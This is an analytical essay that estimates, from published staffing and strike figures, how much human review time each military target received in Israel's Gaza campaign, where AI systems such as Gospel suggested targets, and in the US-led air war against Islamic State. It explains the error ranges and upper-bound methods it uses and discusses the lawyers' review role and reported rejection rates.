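An opinion piece in the Kurdish outlet Rudaw reports Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that targeting 1,000 sites in Iraq in 2003 took 50 to 100 analysts six months, and that in 2026 one person did the equivalent in two weeks. The quotation gives no working hours, but assuming 60-hour weeks, this comes to 78 to 156 hours of work per site in 2003 and about seven minutes in 2026. Palantir sells the software, and the seven minutes may not include time spent by anyone who checked the results.

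If all three errors in the invented case shift the result in the same direction, the review time per item could be as low as 3.3 minutes (67 people spending one hour each on 1,200 items) or as high as 18 hours (600 people spending nine hours each on 300 items). The estimate could then be wrong by a factor of 18 in either direction (3 × 3 × 2), which makes it nearly useless.

But all three errors are unlikely to point the same way at full size. If they are independent, meaning that an error in one is no guide to the error in another, they will often partly cancel. The usual way to combine them is to take logarithms, because the formula multiplies and divides its inputs, and logarithms turn that into adding and subtracting:

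1. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, and that of 2 is about 0.69.
2. Their squares are 1.21, 1.21 and 0.48, which add up to about 2.89 (from the unrounded values).
3. The square root of 2.89 is 1.70.
4. Converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 5.5.

The range is now 11 minutes to 5.5 hours. If the outsider is 90% confident that each of the three input ranges contains the true value, they should be about 90% confident that this range contains the true review time.

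That is still wide, and the same method shows which facts would narrow it most.

| What the outsider learns exactly | Remaining factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 11 minutes to 5.5 hours |
| Number of items | 4.7 | 13 minutes to 4.7 hours |
| Number of staff | 3.7 | 16 minutes to 3.7 hours |
| Number of staff and their review hours | 2 | 30 minutes to 2 hours |

Even a perfect count of the items does little to improve the estimate. Outsiders have understandably put most of their effort into counting targets, because targets are what armies publish. Using the wrong unit can still double or halve the answer. Once the unit is right, an hour spent looking for a better staffing figure would probably improve the estimate more than an hour spent refining the target count.

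### Errors that move together

The factor of 5.5 depends on the errors being independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are.

An army that strikes more targets may also bring in more reviewers. If an outsider then applies the staffing and item count from a quiet month to a busy one, both figures will be too low, but the errors will partly cancel because the estimate divides one by the other. If the two errors were perfectly correlated, the combined error factor would fall from 5.5 to 3.2.

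The time reviewers spend reviewing probably also rises and falls with the number of strikes. In a slow week they spend much of their shift on standby, and in a busy week they spend none. An outsider who assumed that reviewing took up the same share of the shift in both weeks would underestimate the review time per target in the busy week.

Software can instead push the two errors in opposite directions. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* reports that software let a staff a tenth of the usual size plan a campaign as large as the Iraq war, and quotes a European general who describes a move "from ten targets a day to 300". The two claims come from different people and may not describe the same staff, so combining them into a single rate would be wrong. But if armies cut staff while raising the tempo, an outsider with slightly old figures will overestimate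 the number of reviewers and underestimate their workload, and both mistakes make the estimated review time too long. If the two errors always moved in exactly opposite directions, the combined factor would rise to 8.2, and the estimate would range from about seven minutes to eight hours.

It is unclear which pattern is more common. The practical remedy is to use a staffing figure and a target count from the same force in the same weeks, even if a more precise figure exists for another year.

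### What the average hides

Review times cannot be less than zero but have no real upper limit, so a few very long cases tend to pull the average above what most candidates receive. Suppose a tenth of the invented force's 600 candidates are difficult and take nine person-hours each. They use 32,400 of the 36,000 minutes, which leaves less than seven minutes for each of the other 540 candidates, though the average is still exactly 60 minutes.

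People also take different amounts of time to do identical work. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), four Brazilian Air Force analysts took the same ten-question test on doctrine, finishing in 15, 23, 26 and 42 minutes. The average was 26.5 minutes, and the slowest took nearly three times as long as the fastest. The fastest scored eight out of ten, and the other three scored ten. The study attributes the differences in time to how each analyst searched for answers. Four people are too few to draw much from, and a doctrine test is not a target review, but the time needed for real reviews would also vary from target to target.

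Busy days widen the spread. If the invented force had to match the 1,600 targets that Airwars records for the first day of Israel's escalation in Lebanon, with the same staff and approval rate, it could spend about 11 person-minutes reviewing each candidate instead of 60.

A force could quickly measure its own average review time. The Air Force's manual explains how to time a sample of tasks with a stopwatch and calculate how many readings are needed. If target reviews varied as much as the four analysts' test times, about 280 readings would give an average accurate to within 5 per cent. The invented force reviews that many candidates in half a day. Outsiders can't time the reviews, so they need a method that depends on fewer unknowns.

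### The ceiling estimate

A ceiling estimate is the most review time the reviewers could have had, with every doubtful assumption made in their favour. For the invented force, this means assuming that all 200 staff review targets and do nothing else for 12 hours a day, and that they never reject a candidate. They then have 2,400 person-hours for 300 targets, or eight person-hours per struck target.

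The ceiling is eight hours per candidate, eight times the original estimate, because it doubles the share of staff who review, the share of their time spent reviewing and the approval rate, each to 100%. No real staff could work like this, but the average cannot be higher than eight hours whatever the true values of those rates, as long as the staff size, shift length and target count are right. A critic can always argue for a different point estimate, but defending the reviewers by claiming an average above the ceiling would require disputing one of those last three figures.

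To produce a ceiling, those figures should err toward overstating the review time per target. The staffing figure should be the highest credible one. If the invented force might have 600 people, the ceiling is 24 hours, not eight. The target count should be the lowest credible number of separate cases, especially if staff review a cluster of positions together and announce them one by one. Working twelve hours a day without a day off already exceeds the Air Force's 60-hour week, but a limit that nobody could possibly exceed would assume 24 hours a day, which doubles the eight-hour figure to 16 person-hours per target.

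This upper limit covers only the days of the campaign, so any earlier work on a target bank has to be added separately. It is also an average, so a single target could have received much more than eight hours if others received less.

Generous assumptions keep the ceiling safely above the true review time, but they can also make it too high to rule anything out. For example, counting the more than 100,000 people with access to Maven as the invented force's staff would give a ceiling of at least 4,000 hours per target, which is too high to be useful.

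Ceilings are more informative for a single stage, where the staff are fewer and the work is easier to define. If the six lawyers did nothing but review targets for all 12 hours of every shift, they would have 72 hours a day in total. For 300 struck targets, that is at most 14.4 minutes of a lawyer's time each, compared with a ceiling of eight hours for the whole staff. If the force said that a lawyer had examined every target, an outsider could work out from just the number of lawyers, their shifts and the number of targets that the average examination lasted no longer than a quarter of an hour.

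## Gaza: what the reported figures imply

For Gaza, outsiders have a long series of official target totals, a vague figure for the size of the unit that produces targets, and two rough figures for the military lawyers. These come from different people on different dates, and some contradict each other. All the person-hours and person-minutes below are new calculations from these figures.

### Targets struck since October 2023

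The IDF's target totals for the opening days differ. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli publication +972 Magazine, cites an army spokesperson's count of 2,687 targets in the first five days. Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher writing in Opinio Juris, uses an air force count of 3,600 in the first 100 hours, a period 20 hours shorter. Both totals come with a figure of 6,000 bombs, so they probably cover much the same attacks under different counting rules. The army count works out at 537 targets a day and the air force count at 864, so the army count implies about 60 per cent more time per target.

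Airwars reports 11,000 targets by 1 November 2023, and +972 Magazine reports 15,000 by 10 November. Brumfiel's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (NPR, 2023) gives 22,000 by mid-December. The IDF's *Operational Targets* (2024) gives about 40,300 by late September 2024.

| Date of the total | Targets struck since 7 October 2023 | Average per day | Average per day since the previous total |
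|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2023 | 2,687 | 537 | |
| 1 November 2023 | 11,000 | 423 | 396 |
| 10 November 2023 | 15,000 | 429 | 444 |
| 14 December 2023 | 22,000 | 319 | 206 |
| 25 September 2024 | 40,300 (from the air) | 114 | 64 |

Airwars' average of 478 a day to 1 November is higher because of its shorter day count.

The pace fell after the middle of November. The average of 206 includes a seven-day truce. Without it, the average is about 260, close to the "as many as 250" a day the army claimed in December. The later drop to 64 a day is less certain because the total of 40,300 covers only air attacks, while the earlier totals may include artillery and naval fire. If they do, the pace in 2024 was higher than the table suggests.

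JNS's *IDF struck nearly 21,000 times across seven theaters in 2025* gives an army figure of about 19,530 targets in Gaza for the year. That averages 54 a day, but the year included long ceasefires. Between the end of the first ceasefire in March and some point in May, Israel struck 2,900 targets, or roughly 40 to 60 a day, according to Israel National News. In September, during the advance into Gaza City, the air force hit more than 140 in 24 hours, as JNS's *IAF hits 140-plus terror targets amid advance into Gaza City* reports. The IDF's *Two Years of the War* (2025) lists only "more than 800" targets for the whole offensive that began in May, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures unless it counts something narrower.

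What counts as one target may also have changed. A senior IDF legal official told The Jerusalem Post in late 2023 that a single tunnel shaft or anti-tank position could now be a meaningful target, whereas the army might have ignored it in earlier wars. Some of the increase in targets per day may therefore come from smaller targets, which could need less checking than an apartment block.

ACLED, an organisation that logs violent events, recorded 10,728 Israeli air strikes, shellings and explosions in Gaza during the first year of the war, while the IDF counted 40,300 targets. That is nearly four targets per event, although ACLED may have missed some attacks and its count includes artillery, which the IDF's does not. If staff reviewed all the targets in an event together, they could have spent nearly four times as long on each review as the IDF's total implies.

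### How long the target bank could last

Some of the checking for the first days must have happened before the war. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, from early November 2023, reports that Israel's Targets Directorate, the military intelligence unit that produces targets, entered the war with several thousand of them in Gaza. If there were 4,000, they could have supplied every target in the first 100 hours, even on the higher count, but at 423 a day they would have run out in under ten days.

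Earlier wars followed that pattern. +972 Magazine's totals for 2008, 2012, 2014 and 2021 work out to roughly 100 to 190 targets a day. Its intelligence sources said rates like these had left the air force with nothing of military value to hit after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. So by November 2023, most of the targets were probably new, and the people on duty during the war had to do all of the checking.

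The pre-war checks on some banked targets may have been of little use, however long they took. Of the 2,687 targets in the first five days, 1,329 were what the IDF calls power targets, which include high-rises and public buildings. A source familiar with the tactic told +972 Magazine that staff compiling such targets had assumed everyone would leave the building before the attack, and so put civilian deaths at zero. The magazine found at least two cases in this war in which Israel brought down residential towers, which it presumed were power targets, without warning. An estimate that assumed an empty building was no use for a tower with people inside.

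### Kochavi's and Mimran's figures

Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's chief of staff until early 2023, gave the best-known comparison of old and new production rates in a 2023 Ynetnews interview, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He said that Israel used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, but that during the 11-day war of May 2021 the new directorate produced 100 a day, and the IDF attacked half of them.

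The figure of 50 targets a year cannot cover everything the IDF found in a normal year. The IDF struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken more than a century to produce at that rate. In +972 Magazine's translation of the same interview, Kochavi says "there were times" when Israel created 50 a year, so he may have been describing the slowest years or one kind of target. JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* reports a much smaller claim he made in 2022, that the IDF now needed a month or two to identify what had once been a year's worth of targets, a 6- to 12-fold increase in speed. Going from 50 a year to 100 a day is a 730-fold increase, but it compares a quiet year with the middle of a war.

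Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told NPR that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. That is 6,000 officer-days of work, or 60 to 120 officer-days per target.

Mimran thinks that Gospel and its associated systems can suggest around 200 targets in 10 to 12 days. If 20 officers still did the human part of the work, each target would take about one officer-day. But Mimran does not say the staff stayed at 20. His figures probably describe the war of May 2021, because its length matches and Brumfiel reports that Gospel supplied about 200 targets in it. By then the directorate had hundreds of people.

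Kochavi's figures for the same war give a different estimate. If "hundreds" means 200 to 500 people, producing 100 targets a day took two to five person-days per target, between a twelfth and a sixtieth of Mimran's earlier 60 to 120. The reduction would have been larger still if 20 officers had produced the same output. Some of the extra output came from assigning more people, which officials tend to leave out when they credit the software.

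All these figures cover the work of producing a target, from searching the intelligence to assembling a file, so even the single officer-day would not measure review time.

### What "hundreds" of staff could do

In early November 2023, the IDF still put its target-producing staff at "hundreds of soldiers", according to The Times of Israel. The table below assumes 200 to 500 people working 12 hours each, or 2,400 to 6,000 person-hours a day.

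| Targets per day | Person-hours per target with 200 staff | Person-hours per target with 500 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 produced (May 2021) | 24 | 60 |
| 150 produced (autumn 2023) | 16 | 40 |
| 423 struck (to 1 November 2023) | 5.7 | 14 |
| 478 struck (Airwars' average) | 5 | 13 |
| 864 struck (first 100 hours) | 2.8 | 6.9 |

If "hundreds" meant 900, the right-hand column would be 1.8 times as high.

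The row for 150 a day fits the directorate best. *Seek and destroy* gives that number as the directorate's average output. The Times of Israel's report supports it, with 1,200 new targets since the ground offensive had begun the week before, or roughly 170 to 200 a day.

The IDF was striking far more targets than the directorate was producing. At 150 a day, the directorate would have produced about 4,200 new targets in the first four weeks, and the IDF struck 12,000. Even if the pre-war bank had held 5,000 targets and the IDF struck all of them, nearly 3,000 of the targets struck would have come from neither the bank nor the new production. *Seek and destroy* says the directorate had tripled its list. If the 4,200 new targets tripled the list, the bank had held only about 2,100, and the IDF struck about 5,700 targets that were never on the list.

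Some of these were probably repeat attacks on old targets. Others must have come from elsewhere, such as the regional command, the divisions or troops in the field. Their staff are not part of the "hundreds", so dividing the directorate's hours by all targets struck underestimates the time per target. The bottom three rows of the table are useful mainly as a warning about this error, because an outsider would get those figures from the two most widely quoted numbers.

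Before the war, by contrast, the IDF produced targets faster than it attacked them. A senior officer in charge of the target bank told The Jerusalem Post in 2023, according to +972 Magazine, that AI had made this possible for the first time. Kochavi's figures are consistent with this, since the IDF did not attack half of the 2021 targets. If staff spent 24 to 60 person-hours on each target they produced and the IDF attacked half, they spent 48 to 120 person-hours per target attacked, but half of those hours went to targets the IDF did not attack.

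### Hours of work and seconds of checking

The 16 to 40 person-hours available for each new target are consistent with insiders' accounts of approvals lasting seconds, because most of the directorate's people produce targets and apparently few check them. Some write software, such as an app built early in the war that assigns bombs, missiles or shells to targets.

A source who worked there told +972 Magazine that staff prepared targets automatically and followed a checklist, with no time to look deeply into any of them. "We are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate," the source said. A former intelligence officer said a person would look over each target before the attack but did not need to spend much time on it.

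Final checks can take up very little of the available staff time. At 20 seconds each, the figure insiders gave for some approvals, one person could check 478 targets in 2.7 hours. If the directorate had 200 staff, that would be about 0.1% of their combined working hours for the day, and less if it had more.

Lack of staff does not explain such short checks. Two people on duty around the clock could have given each of the 478 daily targets six minutes, and a unit of hundreds could very likely have spared them. Pressure to produce many targets seems a likelier cause, as does a sudden rush of candidates, which would leave the checkers overwhelmed on some days and idle on others.

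Commanders can also approve targets in bulk. +972 Magazine's sources describe a general order called "Collateral Damage 5", which authorised strikes on every target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. One of them said that in earlier wars a house with that rating would not always get approval. Under such an order, one decision covers hundreds of files, so the commander's time per target falls close to zero. The predicted death count then matters a great deal, because it may be the only part of the file that anyone reads again.

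Urgent targets get little time at any stage. In one case during the ground offensive, a sensor spotted a Hamas squad preparing to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli troops. *Seek and destroy* reports that within six minutes intelligence staff had directed more sensors at the squad and a nearby jet had been assigned to attack it. Ten people working for the full six minutes would have spent one person-hour on the case. A squad aiming a missile at soldiers presumably needs less investigation than a family home, so six minutes could have been enough.

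Fire Factory, another system, may have merged two review stages. Mimran and a co-author, Gal Dahan, describe it as combining target development with the analysis of which weapon to use. Elliott calls this a red flag, because the intelligence staff who identify a target should be separate from the operations staff who plan its destruction. Brian Cox, a former American military lawyer, replied beneath the article that no such separation exists and that the two groups work better side by side. Whoever is right, an outsider who counts intelligence validation and the estimate of civilian harm as separate checks could be counting the same few minutes twice.

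The IDF describes more steps, starting with an analyst who examines each of Gospel's suggestions. Mimran and Dahan also describe a "target room", where legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers analyse the proposals and sometimes send them back. The army told +972 Magazine that it attacks military targets, not civilians, and gives warnings when circumstances allow.

Elliott thinks both accounts are largely true, with the army describing how the process should work and the insiders describing what happened in the first weeks. Cox objects that the insiders are anonymous, so nobody outside can judge how reliable they are. The staffing figures don't support either view much, because the directorate had enough hours to check every target it produced carefully, but it could also have spent nearly all of those hours producing more targets.

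### The lawyers' share

The senior legal official who spoke to The Jerusalem Post in late 2023 said that the branch advising on operations had about three dozen full-time lawyers and more than 100 reservists, spread across headquarters, the regional commands and the divisions. The IDF has not published how many of these roughly 136 people check targets. The IDF's *International Law Division* (2021) says that the lawyers advise on military operations and serve Southern Command, which runs the war in Gaza, but gives no staff numbers.

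Elliott relays Mimran's "close" estimate that Southern Command had at most 50 lawyers on a rotating watch. He subtracts those who had not yet reported for duty and those with other work, divides the rest into 12-hour shifts, and arrives at perhaps ten lawyers checking targets at any one time. He finds it implausible that they could have diligently checked 36 targets an hour. These figures imply just under 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target, though Elliott does not calculate this himself.

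| Lawyers on duty at once | First 100 hours (864 targets a day) | To 1 November 2023 (423 a day) | December 2023 (250 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Elliott's estimate) | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 25 (half of Mimran's 50) | 42 minutes | 85 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 68 (half of the IDF's 136) | 1.9 hours | 3.9 hours | 6.5 hours |

These are ceilings, and they assume that every target reaches a lawyer.

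The estimate in the bottom row is far too high because the lawyers had other work. According to a later article in The Jerusalem Post, they advised on evacuations of more than a million people, wrote rules of engagement for up to 50,000 ground troops, and dealt with mass detention, tunnels and humanitarian aid, while covering other fronts. However, ten may be slightly low for the first week, because according to the same article the department's lawyers were essentially in position by 11:30 a.m. on 7 October.

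Seventeen minutes is tight, and it falls to eight if the lawyers spent half of each shift on breaks, meetings and waiting. Using the lower total for the first days, 2,687 targets, would raise the 17 minutes to 27. Elliott's conclusion still depends on how much a lawyer has to do for each target. Eight minutes might be enough to confirm that nothing had changed at a rocket-launching site the IDF had attacked before, but it would not be enough to question the intelligence behind a strike on an inhabited building.

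If some targets never reached the lawyers, they had longer for each one they saw. Earlier accounts of the exemptions differ, so the share could be anywhere from nearly all targets to a minority. In *'International defenders'*, an article from the first weeks of the war, Zimuki reports that legal officials examined the target bank mainly to judge whether the expected harm was proportionate. The officials found individually chosen people the hardest cases, so lawyers may have cleared the simpler targets in batches and kept their time for the difficult ones. If only a quarter of targets were reviewed individually, Elliott's ten lawyers could have spent over an hour on each.

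Cox sees nothing wrong with sending lawyers only some of the files. He reviewed thousands of targets and often found problems others had missed, including some that would have led to civilian deaths. But he thinks having a lawyer review every file is good practice when there is time, not a legal requirement, and he would prefer commanders who know the law well enough to raise doubts themselves. Elliott answers that Israel defends its air campaign by pointing to its legal review, so it is fair to ask how much review there was. He also argues that most targets in the first week were not urgent and that the army could have slowed down.

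The argument that there were too few lawyers applies mainly to the autumn of 2023. In 2024, Ynetnews reported that the army was turning its international law department into a division and recruiting dozens of lawyers, largely to prepare for legal battles abroad. By then, Israel was striking perhaps 64 targets a day in Gaza from the air. Even ten lawyers on duty around the clock would have had nearly four hours for each target, except on days when Lebanon or another front needed their time. If legal review was superficial in 2024, a lack of lawyers was probably not the reason.

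### How many targets the army rejected

In May 2025, Israeli defence officials told Ynetnews that the approval process had disqualified hundreds of potential targets, because of disproportionate harm or because hostages might be nearby. They said every officer in the process could halt a strike. The officials apparently did not say what period this covered or how many candidates were reviewed, so any approval rate would be a guess.

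These estimates assume that "hundreds" means 200 to 900 rejections and that the IDF struck every target it approved. If the rejections all came after the ceasefire ended in March, when the IDF struck 2,900 targets, the approval rate was between 76 and 94 per cent. If they span the whole period since October 2023, in which the IDF struck more than 43,000 targets, the rate was at least 98 per cent. Including rejected candidates would cut the estimated time per review by about a quarter if the approval rate was 76 per cent, but would hardly change it if the rate was 94 per cent or above.

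Kochavi said the IDF attacked 50 per cent of its new targets in 2021, but this figure is not an approval rate. The other half may have included approved targets that had not yet been attacked when the war ended, as well as rejected ones.

The army may once have been unable to calculate the rate. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, studied Gospel's use in the 2021 war. It found that the army had not kept data on the potential targets its analysts rejected, so Gospel had plenty of examples of targets but too few of non-targets. Blaise Misztal, the group's vice president for policy, told NPR that he hoped the army had since fixed this.

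A count of rejections would also mix different kinds of checks. According to the later article in The Jerusalem Post, intelligence officers responsible for the hostages often disrupted planned attacks that the law would have allowed. Those cases show that somebody was checking the plans, but they are little evidence of whether anyone would have stopped an attack to protect Palestinian civilians. Zimuki's officials gave better evidence of that when they described earlier cases in which the army cancelled bombing missions already in the air after learning that many innocent people were likely to die.

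Herzi Halevi, who succeeded Kochavi and led the IDF for the first 17 months of the war, has denied that legal advice ever affected his decisions or those of his immediate subordinates. "Not once has anyone restricted me," he told residents of an Israeli village in 2025, in a recording that Portside relays. Lawyers may still have rejected targets at lower levels, before the proposals reached him. His denial also covers only his time in command, which ended in March 2025, and some or all of the rejections that officials cited in May 2025 could have come after he left.

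## Iraq and Syria: slow campaigns and small cells

The American-led campaign against Islamic State ran far more slowly than Israel's in Gaza, and outsiders know more about who checked its strikes. *The Air War Against the Islamic State* (Tarini, Haberman and Zeman, 2021), a history from the research institute RAND based on interviews with more than 50 participants, gives rough staff numbers for the control rooms that handled most strikes. Those rooms had hours of staff time per strike on average, so the campaign is a good test of whether plentiful time led to careful review.

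None of the sources divides the coalition's strikes by its staff, so the times per strike below are all new calculations.

### The coalition's pace

CJTF-OIR's *Combined Joint Task Force*, a monthly report on civilian casualties, records 34,573 strikes from August 2014 to the end of August 2019. That averages 19 strikes a day, or about 36 targets a day at the campaign's ratio of 1.9 targets per strike, though few months were close to this average.

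| Period | Strikes | Strikes per day |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 to May 2015 | 4,084 | 14 |
| June 2017 (attack on Raqqa begins) | about 1,100 | 37 |
| September 2017 | about 1,540 | 51 |
| January to September 2018 | 1,464 | 5 |
| October 2018 to March 2019 | 4,217 | 23 |
| April to August 2019 | 109 | fewer than 1 |

The last three rows come from subtracting each official total from the next, using the 30,247 strikes by September 2018 in Airwars' *Military Reports* and the 34,464 by March 2019 in CJTF-OIR (2019). The first row needs a correction. Tarini and colleagues describe the 4,084 strikes as additional to the 1,377 in 2014, but their average of 408 a month is correct only if 4,084 is the total for all ten months. The coalition had counted 2,893 strikes by mid-March 2015, which also fits the lower total.

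The figure for June 2017 is also an estimate. Tarini and colleagues report 154 strikes a week in Raqqa, Islamic State's capital in Syria, and say these were 59 per cent of all coalition strikes, which implies a total of about 260 a week. Part of the increase in 2017 came from the task force including more artillery in its count from February, and more again from April.

The published figures for the height of the bombing are in munitions. Coalition aircraft released 5,004 munitions in August 2017, or 161 a day, and about half fell on Raqqa.

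Mosul, the group's capital in Iraq, received 57 per cent of all the weapons that coalition aircraft released between October 2016 and April 2017. But the coalition conducted only 100 to 150 strikes a month there during the heaviest fighting, fewer than the 253 it had conducted in January 2015 at Kobani, a much smaller town on the Turkish border. At that rate, the reviewers for Mosul had only three to five strikes a day to review. A B-52 crew member described a heavier load, recalling that two or three sets of target coordinates an hour were common at the height of the battle.

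### The strike cells

Most attacks went through a strike cell, a control room where staff watched drone video, checked the target, chose a weapon and directed the aircraft. Khan (2021), who obtained the Pentagon's assessments of civilian casualties for *The New York Times*, lists intelligence experts, weapons specialists, analysts who worked on limiting civilian casualties, lawyers and weather officers among the people involved.

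The two main cells in Iraq were in Baghdad and Erbil. An Air Force officer told Tarini and colleagues that they had about 50 people, which probably means 50 each but could be the total for both. The officer also said that special operations cells in Syria ran around the clock with just 20 people. The American targeting cell of the 2003 invasion was far larger, with about 2,000.

| Staff of the cells | Person-hours per day (12-hour shifts) | Per strike at 19 a day | Per strike at 51 a day |
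|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in Baghdad, 50 in Erbil, 20 in Syria | 1,440 | 76 | 28 |
| 50 across Baghdad and Erbil, 20 in Syria | 840 | 44 | 16 |

These estimates are upper limits for the cells alone, because they count even the weather officer and the people keeping aircraft apart as reviewing targets all day. They leave out some smaller cells that worked with particular Iraqi units, and everyone at the air operations centre in Qatar.

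The cells in Syria had the least time for each strike. If the 20 people there handled all of Raqqa's 22 strikes a day in June 2017, they had about 11 person-hours for each. The work also came in bursts. As Syrian forces closed in on the city, controllers had to direct three or four strikes at a time in a cylinder of airspace only four or five nautical miles across. A reviewer handling four targets at once would have had less time for each than the 11-hour average.

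Dynamic targets went through a short process. Aircrew, a strike cell or local ground forces proposed the target, and the strike cell checked it and chose a weapon for it. In Iraq, an American commander and an Iraqi or Kurdish official both had to approve the attack.

Khan quotes typed messages from one such series of strikes, in East Mosul in January 2017. A ground controller and an aircrew, working from Erbil and Doha, noted a man with a rifle and watched another run in and out of a building. They entered a count of the men, women and children they had seen, judged that Islamic State was using the building, and bombed it. After a further strike flattened the building, someone typed "looks like children as well". The building was an abandoned school, and Islamic State had ordered three families to move into it.

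### Weeks of waiting for a deliberate target

The air operations centre at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar ran the slower process for deliberate targets, but it handled few of them at first. When Lieutenant General Charles Brown took over the air campaign in June 2015, he found that well over 90 per cent of strikes were dynamic.

A deliberate target typically took three to six weeks to prepare and check. One officer said approval took 34 days in Mosul, while Islamic State moved its equipment about every two weeks. Commanders eventually created a faster process that took 48 to 72 hours.

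Those weeks are a poor measure of the hours of work, because much of the delay was a wait for drones, which hiring more analysts would not have shortened. Each deliberate target needed a set number of hours of uninterrupted video to show whether civilians were present, and commanders preferred to keep the drones over friendly troops.

American forces had spent more than a decade mostly supporting troops on the ground, and Tarini and colleagues found that the air commander also had too few analysts who knew how to build a set of targets from scratch. In the first year, the process could produce only a handful of deliberate targets at a time. Brown's command made up for this by drawing on intelligence organisations across the Defense Department. That probably improved the targets, but it makes the staff harder to count, since an analyst in another agency might have spent a week on a target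 without appearing in any staffing figure for Qatar.

Some of that work led to no strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gradualism to a Fault* (2021), adapted from a book by the air power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, describes specialists in South Carolina who had been preparing detailed folders on Islamic State's cash and oil since early 2015. The White House turned down the requested strikes for fear of killing civilians. Dividing the specialists' hours by the number of strikes conducted would wrongly assign the time spent on those folders to the targets that were struck.

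The best-documented use of the deliberate process was the campaign against Islamic State's oil business, which ran from October 2015 to October 2017. It involved about 4,000 strikes, between five and six a day, on 5,945 targets. Even in this campaign, staff often prepared a target in advance and then waited until an aircraft had bombs left over from another mission. Such a strike can look dynamic to the pilot even though analysts finished most of the checking weeks earlier.

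No one has published an approval rate for the coalition. Only 26 per cent of attack flights released a weapon in the first ten months, but that figure can't be used as an approval rate because many of the other crews never found a target to propose.

### Who could approve a strike

The four-star general in charge of Central Command approved the first strikes in August 2014, and for some time afterward a single three-star general in the region approved them all. Tarini and colleagues say that in autumn 2014 he passed this authority to the one-star generals who ran the strike cells. Lambeth dates this change a year later, after September 2015. They may be describing different strikes, since Lambeth is writing about those that might kill a significant number of civilians. Early in the campaign, any strike that might kill even one civilian needed a more senior commander's approval.

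In late 2016, the coalition let colonels in the two Iraqi cells approve strikes, along with some commanders advising troops near the front. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the coalition before this change did not have enough approving officers to guarantee an answer at any hour. Keeping one approver on duty day and night in both Baghdad and Erbil takes nearly six officers if each works the 60-hour week that the Air Force plans on in wartime, so two generals could not have done it without being woken up.

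Some approval at night must have been possible earlier, though, because aircraft patrolled over Kobani 24 hours a day in the winter of 2014, and the air commander at the time said authorisation there took minutes.

Elsewhere that year, pilots complained that approval routinely took more than half an hour and sometimes hours. The number of strikes can't explain such waits, because at 14 a day two generals would have had seven decisions each. In Kobani, by contrast, civilians had fled, the front line was clear, several drones were watching the town, and no government had to give its consent. The long waits in Iraq probably came from a lack of those conditions rather than from longer reviews.

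In Mosul, delegation had no appreciable effect on the number of strikes, partly because the strike cells could usually approve an attack faster than the commanders near the front. Around Raqqa, it sped up approvals and let the special operations cells authorise more strikes. Delegation did not itself add lawyers or intelligence analysts, so unless those groups also grew, they had less time for each strike.

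### One lawyer's seat

*Lawyers provide operational advice to CAOC commanders*, an undated feature by Kurle, an Air Force public affairs officer, gives a rare count of lawyers at the centre in Qatar. It describes a legal team of four, with at least one lawyer on the operations floor at all times. The feature discusses battles in Afghanistan and Iraq but never mentions Islamic State, so it almost certainly describes the earlier wars there. The size of the team may have changed by 2014.

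Three of the lawyers worked on the floor. To keep one seat filled around the clock, each would have had to work 56 hours a week, close to the Air Force's wartime standard. One seat provides 1,440 minutes of a lawyer's time a day. The table assumes that the later campaign had one such seat and that no other lawyer was involved.

| Pace | Strikes per day | Lawyer's minutes per strike | Lawyer's minutes per target (at 1.9 per strike) |
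|---|---|---|---|
| First ten months | 14 | 103 | 54 |
| Close to the five-year average | 20 | 72 | 38 |
| June 2017 | 37 | 39 | 20 |
| September 2017 | 51 | 28 | 15 |
| Far above any month in the table of strikes | 150 | 9.6 | 5 |

A single lawyer could have spent more than an hour on each strike at the coalition's usual pace, but less than ten minutes on each if there had been 150 a day, roughly the rate at which Israel's directorate was producing new targets in the autumn of 2023.

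The lawyer in Qatar shared the work of reviewing strikes. Khan reports that lawyers also sat in the strike cells, which conducted the dynamic strikes, and that legal review was the last official step for both dynamic and deliberate targets. The centre's lawyers would mainly have handled the deliberate strikes that it directed. In the busiest three months of the oil campaign, the coalition attacked just over 1,300 oil targets, or about 14 a day, which leaves around 100 minutes of one lawyer's time for each. The actual time was probably shorter, because the centre also served the war in Afghanistan and its lawyers trained aircrews and helped to write guidance.

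The number of lawyers in each strike cell is unknown. If one lawyer were on duty around the clock in each of Baghdad, Erbil and Qatar, 20 strikes a day would allow an average of about three and a half hours of legal time per strike.

The lawyers clearly did not use all of the time available. Kurle writes that checks on targets that appear in battle must be finished "in a matter of minutes". The chief legal adviser insisted that working quickly did not mean cutting procedures short, which may well be true if the lawyer already knows the rules and the evidence is clear. But in that case the target's urgency limited the review time, and a second lawyer on the floor would not have extended it.

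### Talon Anvil

Talon Anvil, a secret American special operations cell in Syria with a much worse reputation than the others, found targets and directed strikes from 2014 to 2019. Stars and Stripes (2021), summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that it worked around the clock and at times had fewer than 20 people. It may overlap with the 20-person cells that Tarini and colleagues describe.

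Nobody has published how many strikes Talon Anvil conducted. Khan says only that it was responsible for a significant portion of the air war in Syria. A deliberately high guess is 20 strikes a day, which is more than the whole coalition averaged in both countries. The calculation also assumes three shifts of eight hours:

1. Twenty people working eight hours each supply 160 person-hours a day.
2. Divided among 20 strikes, that is 8 person-hours per strike.
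3. Six or seven people are on duty at any moment, and a strike takes place every 72 minutes on average.

With 15 people instead of 20, the result is 6 person-hours. Even if the cell had conducted all of the coalition's 51 strikes a day in September 2017, 20 people would have had about 3 person-hours for each.

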